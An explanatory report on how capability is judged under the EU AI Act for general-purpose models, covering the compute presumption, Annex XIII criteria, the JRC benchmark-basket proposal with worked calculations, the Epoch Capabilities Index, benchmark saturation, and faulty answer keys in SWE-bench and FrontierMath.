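# Benchmarks, autonomy and other criteria for judging whether a general-purpose AI model has high-impact capabilities

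## What are high-impact capabilities, and who has to judge them?

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task competently, and companies can build it into many products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known examples. Since August 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has placed duties on the companies that develop such models, and heavier duties on those that develop the most capable ones. Someone therefore has to decide whether each new model is among the most capable. The Act calls the abilities that put a model in this group "high-impact capabilities".

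Most of the difficulty in deciding whether a model has high-impact capabilities lies in choosing and interpreting the evidence. Models differ in more than overall strength. One may write better software while another knows more chemistry, and the same model can do well or badly depending on the software built around it.

### The definition

Article 3 of the Act, whose official wording the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the ...". The definition compares models with each other and doesn't list abilities or set a fixed level, so the bar rises whenever the best models improve.

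The word "recorded" matters because an assessor cannot compare a model against a capability that nobody has measured. The definition does not specify how many of the leading models' capabilities a new model has to match. A model that equals the best in mathematics but falls well short elsewhere could therefore qualify or not, depending on who interprets the text.

All of this applies only if the model counts as general-purpose. Article 3 requires "significant generality" and competence across a wide range of distinct tasks, and it exempts models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

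The definition of "systemic risk" is a little circular. It means a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights. Because the definition ties the risk to the capabilities, a model that is as capable as the leading ones enters the class without anyone having to demonstrate a particular danger.

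The amendments of July 2026 left these definitions on general-purpose models unchanged. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the Article 3 definition of a "safety component" and added two definitions about company size.

### Two routes to the classification

Article 51 turns the definition into a legal status, "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the text as of 27 July 2026, after the Omnibus, and marks no changes to it. A model can acquire this status in two ways.

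On the first, a model falls into the class if it has high-impact capabilities, which assessors establish with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". On the second, the Commission decides that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, considering the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts.

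The first route depends on a fact about the model, whether or not any official has looked at it, while the second requires a decision. The second route is also wider because it includes the words "or an impact", so a model of middling ability with an enormous number of users could in principle qualify through its reach.

The first route would be hard to use if every case needed a full assessment, so Article 51(2) sets a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities once the computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each sustained 10^15 operations a second would reach that total in about eleven and a half days. A provider (the Act's word for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception.

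One of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act sets out what counts towards the total, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* reproduces it in full. The count is cumulative and covers the activities meant to improve the model before deployment, including pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns from a very large body of data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (later, more targeted training). The recital describes training compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" when the Act entered into force in August 2024.

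The case for using training computation anyway is mostly about timing. The Commission requires providers to notify it when they are developing a model with systemic risk. According to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the first large pre-training run. At that stage there is no finished model to test, but the developer already knows roughly how much computation it plans to use. This is the crudest evidence, but test results come later, and some of the best evidence arrives after the decision is due. According to Recital 111, people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better after its release, or once businesses start to work with it.

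Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when they no longer reflect the state of the art, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators. It does this through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that the Commission can pass by itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. In the July 2026 text, the training-compute threshold is still 10^25 floating-point operations, and Article 51 names no benchmark.

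### What a test measures

Judging a model by its performance requires a few distinctions that the legal text mostly takes for granted.

The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk explains that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes an AI system. The most important of these for capability is the scaffold, or harness, which is the software that gives a model tools and memory and lets it act in a loop. If someone asks a model to repair a faulty program, the model on its own can write one reply, without testing whether it works. Inside a scaffold, the same model can open the files, run the program, read the error message and try again, perhaps fifty times, and its success rate may be very different.

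A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It might be several hundred exam questions with an answer key, or a set of real software faults with automatic checks on whether the repair works. Because everyone runs the same tasks, benchmarks allow the comparison that the Article 3 definition calls for. But each score applies only to a model in a particular set-up, which includes the prompt, the scaffold and the number of attempts.

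Elicitation means finding the set-up in which a model performs best. Testers try different instructions, add tools, allow repeated attempts and sometimes train the model a little further on the kind of task being tested. Because results depend on the set-up, success is stronger evidence than failure. A model that solves a problem has shown that it can, provided the answer was not in its training data, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have been tested by people who stopped too early.

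Then there is run-time compute, the computation spent when someone uses a model, as opposed to the training compute spent to make it. Many current models do better on hard problems when they can work through more intermediate steps or make several attempts, and all of that costs computation at the time of use. The 10^25 presumption ignores it. Two companies could run the same model, one cheaply and one at a hundred times the expense per question, and get quite different performance from a model with a single training figure. (The boundary is a little untidy, since a developer that runs one model in order to produce synthetic training data for another does have to count that computation.)

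### The criteria in Annex XIII

When the Commission takes the second route it makes what Recital 111 describes as an "overall assessment". The recital's examples of relevant criteria include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, and the kinds of input and output that a model handles. The criteria about capability sit together in point (e) of Annex XIII. Each could mean something like this:

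- Benchmarks and other evaluations of capability: how well the model scores on set tasks, and how that compares with the scores of other models.
- The number of tasks that it can do without additional training: how broad its abilities are as it comes from the developer.
- Adaptability to new, distinct tasks: how quickly and how well it picks up something that it could not do before, whether from a few examples, from instructions or from further training.
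- Autonomy: how long and how complicated a piece of work it can carry through without a person stepping in.
- Scalability: how far results improve with more computation or more copies of the model running at once, though the word could also refer to how easily a business can extend the model to more users.
- The tools it has access to: whether it can search the web, run code, control a computer or operate other software, and what it achieves with them.

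The original version of Article 3 defines 68 terms, including "floating-point operation", but not autonomy, adaptability or scalability. Point (e) also attaches no number to any criterion, so an assessor has to choose both what to measure and what level counts as high. The July 2026 amendments seem to have left this unchanged. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amending law, records eleven changes, none of which concerns Annex XIII.

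The Commission has given one hint about how to weigh the criteria. In an answer about AI agents (systems that take in information from their surroundings and act on it), its service desk cites point (e) and says that a model's level of autonomy or its tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. Taken at face value, this means that a model with unremarkable scores on question-and-answer benchmarks could still be designated because it works well unsupervised. But the same answer describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary, so this is not yet a settled rule. It also fits a little awkwardly with the distinction between models and systems. The law classifies models, but tools and much of what looks like autonomy come from the scaffold. Anyone testing a model's autonomy has to choose a scaffold first, and that choice will affect the result.

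### Who decides under the Act

The provider is ordinarily the first to judge whether its model has high-impact capabilities, because it knows how much computation it has used, runs the first tests, and has to notify the Commission. In November 2026 several civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and by researchers including Stuart Russell, sent an open letter to EU leaders. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories argue that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on providers' self-declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. They are campaigning for strict enforcement and so are likely to stress this weakness, but the dependence follows from the design of the system, since a regulator cannot count the operations in a private data centre from outside.

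The second judge is the Commission, acting through its AI Office. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the Commission has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the work. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. A provider that disagrees with a designation can make a reasoned request, which the Commission must consider before deciding whether to reassess the model.

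### Thresholds tied to a harm

A second group judges capability for a different purpose. Several AI developers have policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company commits to further safeguards. These thresholds concern specific dangers, usually help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models for similar abilities.

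Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, is an example of this sort of reasoning. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* says the company restricted access to selected and vetted partners to reduce misuse and give defenders time to adapt. The worry was that people could use Mythos to find and exploit faults in other people's software. That worry would be just as serious if a rival had already released a stronger model.

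The legal test compares a model with other models, whereas developers test whether it could enable a particular harm. If a model completes 60 per cent of the tasks on a hacking benchmark, that score means little under Article 3 until one knows how the leading models do. If they complete 90 per cent, this is evidence against the model having high-impact capabilities, at least in that field. A developer concerned about cyberattacks has to find out whether a model that scores 60 per cent would let an attacker do something that was previously out of reach, regardless of how other models score.

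The legal test and developers' thresholds can therefore give different results. A model that leads the field when no model is dangerous meets the legal test without crossing any developer's threshold. Later, once the field has advanced, a model well behind the leaders may be able to help someone do serious damage. The legal definition alone would not cover that model, though the 10^25 presumption and the Commission's power of designation still might.

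The Act deals with specific harms once a model is in the class. Its provider then has to address risks that include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Whether a model is in the class depends on how it compares with other models, while these duties require the provider to examine what the model could do to people. An evaluation of hacking ability may be used both to classify a model and to assess its risks, and it is easy to quote a result from one use as though it applied to the other.

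### The expert proposals

The Act contains no procedure for measuring high-impact capabilities, so the Commission sought outside help. On 14 October 2025 its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, announced six studies on general-purpose models, covering compute thresholds, model categorisation, capability benchmarks, safety benchmarks and reach. Fifteen external experts had produced the studies with the AI Office between September 2024 and June 2025.

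The studies are not official policy, although they carry the Commission's name on the cover. The editors' note states that the contents are the authors' opinion and in no way the Commission's position. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) wrote the study that bears most directly on Article 3, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They state that their report does not cover whether their method would be a suitable technical tool for classifying models under Article 51.

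Hobbhahn and his co-authors consider benchmark results potentially more robust than a FLOP count, partly because a model's ability can depend heavily on the quality of its training data, which a FLOP count does not measure. They propose running each model on a basket of existing benchmarks, combining the scores into one measure, and comparing the result with a reference model's. They treat the choice of reference model as a question of law, policy and risk, and leave it to the enforcement authority.

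## How can many benchmark scores be turned into one capability score with a threshold?

Under the Article 3 definition, a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches the most advanced models. Benchmark results often conflict on this, so a yes-or-no decision requires a rule for weighing one result against another. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose such a rule in their study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC). They publish their data and calculations, so readers can check what result the rule would give in a close case.

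### Choosing the tests

The paper starts with rules for which benchmarks may go into the basket. A benchmark should be widely accepted, and a rough sign of this is that more than 100 papers cite it or that developers use it to compare leading models. It should measure general ability, or at least add a skill that the rest of the basket misses. Its questions should be public, since providers may have to test their own models, though the authority could keep a hidden set for checking. To limit cost and labour, the authority should choose a smaller subset of the tasks if a run costs more than about $1,000 or if one skilled person needs more than three days to set it up and run it.

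The last rule excludes saturated benchmarks, on which the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Under this rule, a benchmark is saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of the maximum. A regulator may lower that maximum if some answers in the key are wrong.

They suggest six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, a broad test of general knowledge with ten answer options per question.
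- GPQA-diamond, a set of science questions that can each take a human expert more than half an hour.
- MATH-level-5, the hardest of the five levels in a collection of mathematics problems.
- HumanEval, a set of fairly simple programming tasks.
- SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks in repairing real software. The authors would use 50 of them.
- MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, in a "lite" version.

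On the first four benchmarks, the model only has to produce an answer. The proposal calls for step-by-step reasoning without worked examples, at a setting that leaves some randomness in the replies. It averages three runs, except on MMLU-Pro, where one run is enough. SWE-bench Verified and MLE-Bench need a scaffold, and the proposal specifies a plain one with a command line, a Python tool and a file editor. It doesn't require the best possible scaffold because only the differences between models matter. That seems reasonable if a plain scaffold lowers every model's score by about the same amount, but we can't assume it does.

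### From a table of scores to one number

The regulator would keep a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first step is to standardise each column by subtracting its average from each score and dividing by a measure of the scores' spread. Each result shows how far a model is above or below the average model, in units that are comparable across benchmarks.

The next step is principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing a table. Suppose every model were plotted as a dot on a graph, with its score on one benchmark across and its score on another up. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the other, so the dots would form a long, thin cloud running from bottom left to top right. The first principal component is the line along the length of that cloud. A model's position on the line is a single number, and no other straight line would preserve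 more of the differences between the models. The calculation is the same with four benchmarks, although a four-dimensional cloud can't be drawn.

The idea of using this number as a measure of capability comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). An ordinary scaling law relates training compute to a model's error rate. Fitting one is expensive because it involves training the same kind of model at several sizes. Ruan and colleagues instead used 77 public models from 21 families. They assumed that each family turns compute into a few underlying capabilities at its own rate, and that those capabilities determine scores on harder tasks. In symbols, S = θ log C + ν, where C is training compute, S is capability, and θ and ν are constants for the family.

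The data fitted this well. Within each family, the first component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). It explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the top three components together explained about 97 per cent. The authors interpret these three as general ability, reasoning and programming. They could also predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from simple benchmark scores, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) summarises the results as showing that laws of this kind predict performance more accurately than laws based on compute or parameter counts.

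These differences in efficiency between families are another reason not to rely on a FLOP count alone. The JRC formula uses only the compression step, and it neither includes compute nor forecasts performance. Ruan's successful predictions suggest that a compressed score is informative, but they can't show where a legal threshold should go.

For their worked example, Hobbhahn and colleagues ran 33 models on the first four benchmarks and left out the two agent tests. With each score written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the first component comes to:

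Score = 2.60 M + 3.27 G + 2.30 L + 1.98 H − 5.25

where M is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval.

The constant at the end sets the average model in the table to zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest coefficient mainly because of the standardising. The models' scores spread less on GPQA-diamond than on HumanEval (about 15 points against 24, working back from the published weights), so one point on GPQA-diamond counts for more. After standardising, the benchmarks' shares of the weight are 0.264, 0.251, 0.251 and 0.233, in the order of the formula, which is close to a plain average. The authors also offer a simplified version with equal weights, or weights that the authority chooses, and think it would lose very little.

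I would be more cautious about one property of the method if a regulator used it on a wider basket. 

Principal component analysis gives the most weight to benchmarks whose scores correlate with the rest. The selection rules call for benchmarks that are as diverse as possible, but a benchmark of an unusual skill would get a low weight if it ranked models differently from the others.

The first three components in the example explain 69, 18 and 6 per cent of the variation, which is less than Ruan and his co-authors found. The result is even weaker than it looks, because four benchmarks yield only four components, so the first three were almost bound to explain most of the variation.

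### The reference model and the tiers

The authors base the score's threshold on a reference model that the regulator regards as a borderline case. For illustration they use OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model just below it in their table is Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral.

| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o: score | GPT-4o: weighted | Mistral Large: score | Mistral Large: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
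| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.911 | 0.697 | 1.812 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.436 | 0.419 | 1.370 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.095 | 0.556 | 1.279 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.786 | 0.866 | 1.715 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 | | −5.25 |
| Total | | | 0.98 | | 0.93 |

With unrounded weights, GPT-4o's total is 0.99, which becomes the threshold, and Mistral Large's is 0.94. Mistral Large therefore falls short by about 0.05, although it scores eight points higher than GPT-4o in mathematics.

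The authors put the tests in tiers so that developers of weaker models don't have to pay for the whole basket. A model that scores below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro is ruled out immediately. The rest take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with minimum scores of 40 and 45 per cent. Only models that pass this tier take the remaining tests and get a combined score. The authors call these percentages illustrative. Their wording leaves it slightly unclear whether a model must fail one or both of the middle-tier tests to be ruled out, though their summary suggests that one is enough.

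On that stricter reading, MMLU-Pro removes 19 of the 33 models and the middle tier removes three more. Nine of the remaining eleven, including GPT-4o itself, reach the GPT-4o threshold, while Mistral Large and Amazon's Nova Pro do not. In this example, the cheap tests therefore remove 22 of the 24 excluded models, and none of those 22 would have passed under the formula.

The authors recommend that the regulator revise the benchmarks, thresholds and measuring instructions every six months. They chose GPT-4o as their own reference model with February 2025 in mind, but by July, before the study came out in October, they already thought that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. If the threshold rises, some models would lose their high-impact status without having changed, because the definition compares models with the current leaders.

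### How much of a small gap is chance?

GPQA-diamond has 198 questions. GPT-4o's 43.9 per cent corresponds to 87 correct answers and Mistral Large's 41.9 per cent to 83. In the formula, each correct answer adds 3.27 divided by 198, or about 0.017, to the capability score, so four more correct answers would have taken Mistral Large over the threshold.

The 198 questions are a sample of the hard science questions that someone could have written, and a different 198 of the same difficulty would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of such differences. For a share p of correct answers to n questions, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, or about 3.5 percentage points for a score of 44 per cent on 198 questions. Multiplying this by the weight of 3.27 gives a little over 0.11 on the index. The gap between the two models is 0.05, so the uncertainty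 from this benchmark alone is more than twice the difference that decides the case, and the other three tests add further error.

The comparison is somewhat better than this suggests, because both models answered the same questions. An unusually hard set would lower both scores, so part of the error cancels out. The remaining error depends on how many questions only one of the models got right. If the models had answered separate sets of 198 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 5 points. With the same set and 50 such questions, it would be about 3.6 points, or 0.12 on the index. Even with only 20, it would be about 0.07 on the index, which is still more than the gap.

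Averaging three runs reduces the random variation in a model's replies, but not the error that comes from the choice of questions. Reducing the GPQA-diamond error for a single model to half the gap would take about 4,000 questions, which specialists would have to write and check. The cost rule instead favors smaller test sets, which increase the error. On a subset of 50 SWE-bench tasks, a model that solves half of them has a standard error of 7 points.

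The legal definition is about capabilities, so it would be hard to defend a decision that depended on which questions somebody happened to pick. If a regulator nevertheless treated these 198 questions as the whole test, only the randomness between runs would matter. Because the threshold is the measured score of the reference model, GPT-4o, that randomness would put GPT-4o itself below the threshold on a fresh run about half the time. The proposal sets no margin of error around the threshold. An authority that adopted the proposal would need one, and a rule for models that fall within it, such as further testing or a look at other evidence.

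### The robustness tests and the case of DeepSeek-R1

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much their ranking changes when the data change. They used Kendall's tau, which compares the order of each pair of models in two rankings. Tau is 1 if every pair keeps its order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if every pair reverses.

Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to the scores gave a tau of 0.97, and noise of 5 points gave 0.91. For noise of 10 points, the study reports two values, 0.72 and 0.82. Leaving out any one benchmark gave a tau between 0.91 and 0.93, and leaving out two gave between 0.80 and 0.88. Removing models when fitting the weights had less effect. Tau averaged 0.98 with 20 of the 33 models removed, and 0.81 when only three remained. The authors conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, but they call the analysis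 preliminary.

These figures support the broad ordering, but they give less support to a threshold, because tau covers the whole table and most pairs of models are too far apart for any plausible error to reverse them. Thirty-three models make 528 pairs, and a tau of 0.97 means that about nine pairs changed order. Those nine are likely to be close neighbours, such as GPT-4o and Mistral Large. The smallest noise level tested, 2.5 points, is less than the sampling error of GPQA-diamond, although the paper describes its noise levels as big perturbations.

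A mistake in the testing can distort a score far more than noise. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, came 31st out of 33 with a score of −2.66. It ranked below small older models such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, while DeepSeek-V3, from the same company, came fifth. According to the paper, R1 kept reaching the test's limit on tokens (the pieces of text that a model writes) before it submitted an answer, so its low score resulted from the test's settings. R1 also got only 49.9 per cent on MMLU-Pro, so the tiered procedure would have dropped it at the first step, and no later test would have exposed the mistake.

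Other rows look doubtful too. QwQ-32B-Preview, another model that reasons at length, scored 80.5 per cent on HumanEval but under 3 per cent on three of the tests, and the same fault may well explain those low scores. Llama 2 7B is listed at 73.3 per cent on MATH-level-5, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview. That is hard to believe, and the score may be one of the few that the authors estimated statistically because the data were missing.

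The authors call the exercise a "mock example" with many known failures and say that a real version would have to be much more rigorous. The weights, threshold and ranking are therefore best read as a demonstration of the procedure. The R1 case still matters for a real version, because a fixed token limit most penalises models that reason at length, and these are the kind of model a regulator would want to identify.

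### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known working index of this kind comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the index. Few models have been tested on the same benchmarks, a problem that the JRC example mostly avoids. The paper's data cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks but contain only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of what a full table would hold.

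Their solution is to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark along with the ability of each model. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 per cent. The slope α describes how quickly scores climb as models improve. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score about 73 per cent, and a model two units above it about 88 per cent. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that have never taken the same test can then share a scale, provided that other models link their tests together.

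The S-shape also handles saturation better than a weighted average does. Near the top of the curve, a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in score, so easy benchmarks barely distinguish strong models from each other and harder ones are needed. However, hardly any model does well on new, very hard benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

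The index has since grown to cover 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. When Epoch has results for several settings of the same model, it uses the highest on each benchmark, which comes closer to measuring what the model can do than the JRC's single fixed procedure. Epoch also rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero, and adjusts the maximum score on benchmarks with a known error rate.

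The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in mid-November 2026 with 173.4, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 169.8. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared.

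Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o is slightly less capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would put it a little under 130, more than 40 points behind Fable 5.2. At 14 points a year, that gap is about three years of progress. If GPT-4o were the reference model for the threshold, many models that are clearly not among the most advanced would now meet it.

Even with this much data, the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is nearly seven points wide, or about half a year of progress at the recent rate. If the scores for Fable 5.2 and Carbon are about as uncertain, a 3.6-point lead doesn't firmly establish which is more capable.

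A further difficulty with setting a legal threshold on this scale is that Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results come in. Epoch AI notes that a model's value can shift slightly even if its own data have not changed, so a provider just under the line could end up over it because of new results for other companies' models. A regulator could avoid that by freezing the calculation between updates, as the JRC proposal in effect does with its fixed weights. The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, though the questions would be the same.

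### What a single number leaves out

Both methods assume that one number can represent a model's ability. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is false but use it because it is simple and works fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, predictions from the single number had an average R² of 0.81. Some of the errors were systematic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

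Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index, which then had 39 benchmarks, to examine what is left after the main dimension. The first component captured about half the variation and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second, which was borderline significant, separated out models that are good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and perhaps mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were four versions of Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, hence the name "Claudiness". The remaining components looked like noise.

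The post gives two possible explanations for the dominant dimension. One deep ability may improve performance on everything, or many separate abilities may rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for the work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The author takes "Claudiness" as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

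The difference matters for a threshold. If one underlying ability explains most of the scores, a model with a middling total is unlikely to be outstanding at anything. But a company could build a model that leads in one field and still falls below the threshold if abilities rise together only because developers choose to invest in all of them. Epoch AI accepts that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their domain. It now publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which is one way to show a model's abilities by field alongside its total score.

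### Which of the six benchmarks still separate models?

Most of the JRC basket was badly outdated by late 2026. Its authors thought in 2025 that HumanEval was plausibly saturated and that MMLU-Pro might be close. In their table, OpenAI's o3-mini already scored 97 per cent on HumanEval and 95 per cent on MATH-level-5.

GPQA-diamond lasted a little longer. In December 2025, *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) collected the scores developers had reported for their leading models, which ranged from 87 to 93.8 per cent. The top three were within 1.4 points, while the standard error at that level is about 1.8 points. The test could no longer rank them, yet it was not saturated under the JRC rule, because all three were more than six points below 100. One point from the ceiling seems too narrow a margin for a test of this size. In September 2026 the benchmarking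 company Artificial Analysis removed GPQA-diamond from its index as saturated, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*.

Among the tests in both Buntz's comparison and the JRC basket, SWE-bench Verified had the most room for improvement, with scores from 76 to 81 per cent. At that level, the standard error is about 1.8 points with all 500 tasks, which is small enough to distinguish the top of the range from the bottom, but about 5.7 points with the subset of 50, which is too large. The benchmark also has flaws that make small score differences hard to trust.

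The current indexes give a similar impression. Epoch AI's index still includes GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and SWE-bench Verified, but not MMLU-Pro, HumanEval or MLE-Bench. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the nine tests in version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, and none of these six is among them. Absence from an index doesn't prove that a test is saturated, and it is unclear whether MLE-Bench is.

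Whether a benchmark is useful also depends on where the threshold is. It only has to separate models near the threshold, and GPQA-diamond could still distinguish a model at GPT-4o's 44 per cent from one at o1-preview's 72. If the regulator sets the threshold close to the current leaders, as the words "most advanced" suggest, the old basket is of little use and harder tests have to replace most of it.

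Updates every six months may be too slow for that. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Epoch had started tracking 13 more benchmarks, after adding nine the month before, and that seven of those 13 fed into its index. Artificial Analysis revised its index twice within about a week in September. According to TRT Haber, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 before the changes. The first revision, which dropped GPQA-diamond and added new tests, cut the lead to 57 to 55, and the second left the two models tied at 53. A threshold of 60 would have covered both models before the revisions and neither afterwards.

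## When does a benchmark score misstate what a model can do?

A benchmark score can be wrong even if a regulator chooses up-to-date tests and allows for chance. The answer key may contain mistakes, or the model's training data may have included the questions. Some of these faults raise a score and others lower it, so no standard adjustment can correct for them.

### Faulty checks and wrong answer keys

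SWE-bench Verified, one of the six tests in the JRC basket, is a well-documented case. Each task comes from a real fault in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the unrepaired code and a description of the fault to fix. Hidden automatic checks then run the repaired program, and the model passes only if the fault is gone and nothing else has broken. OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024 from an older, messier one. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

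Many bad tasks remained in SWE-bench Verified even after more than 5,000 separate reviews. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each task, and a further team re-checked every fault they found. They judged 82 of the tasks (59.4 per cent) to be seriously flawed. In 49 of these, the checks required details of the repair that the description never mentioned. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read type hints (notes in a program about what kind of data it expects), but the checks looked for a function named "get_annotation", so a repair that worked perfectly but used another name failed. In another 26 tasks, the checks tested for extra work that the description had left out.

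The 59.4 per cent error rate applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. These were tasks that a strong model often failed, which is where one would expect to find the bad ones. The 82 bad tasks are 16.4 per cent of all 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit left out the other 362. If those 362 are all sound, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score about 84 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

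OpenAI ran this audit itself, and it competes with other companies on the leaderboard it asked everyone to abandon. No outside group seems to have repeated the audit, although the tasks are public and anyone can inspect OpenAI's examples.

OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation five months later. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then opened the project files and ran the checks for each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the total. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent of the total. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. The engineers' review is only a partial check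 on the automated analysis. They had to form a view before reading that analysis, but they reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged.

Some of these faults inflate scores. The engineers' most common complaint about 9.4 per cent of the tasks was that the checks were too weak, so an incomplete repair could pass. The agents' figure was 4.1 per cent.

By OpenAI's figures, the best models had passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, or 587 tasks. If the engineers' count of 482 sound tasks is right, at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. Weak checks can explain at most 69 of them. Oddly, the remaining 36 or more were on tasks where the checks were supposedly too strict, or the instructions incomplete or misleading. (On the agents' lower counts, the remainder is 26.) Perhaps the reviewers were too harsh, or the models guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding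 code. They may also have seen the original repairs.

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* offers some outside support for the finding. It reports that Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark to promote, found wrong verdicts in roughly a third of the SWE-bench Pro attempts it reviewed. Datacurve counted attempts, while OpenAI counted tasks, so their figures measure different things.

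Errors in a benchmark's problems can distort scores even in mathematics, where each problem has a definite answer. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original, mostly unpublished problems, and its hardest part, Tier 4, is at research level. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The human review that followed found more. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected edition of 12 June repaired 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350.

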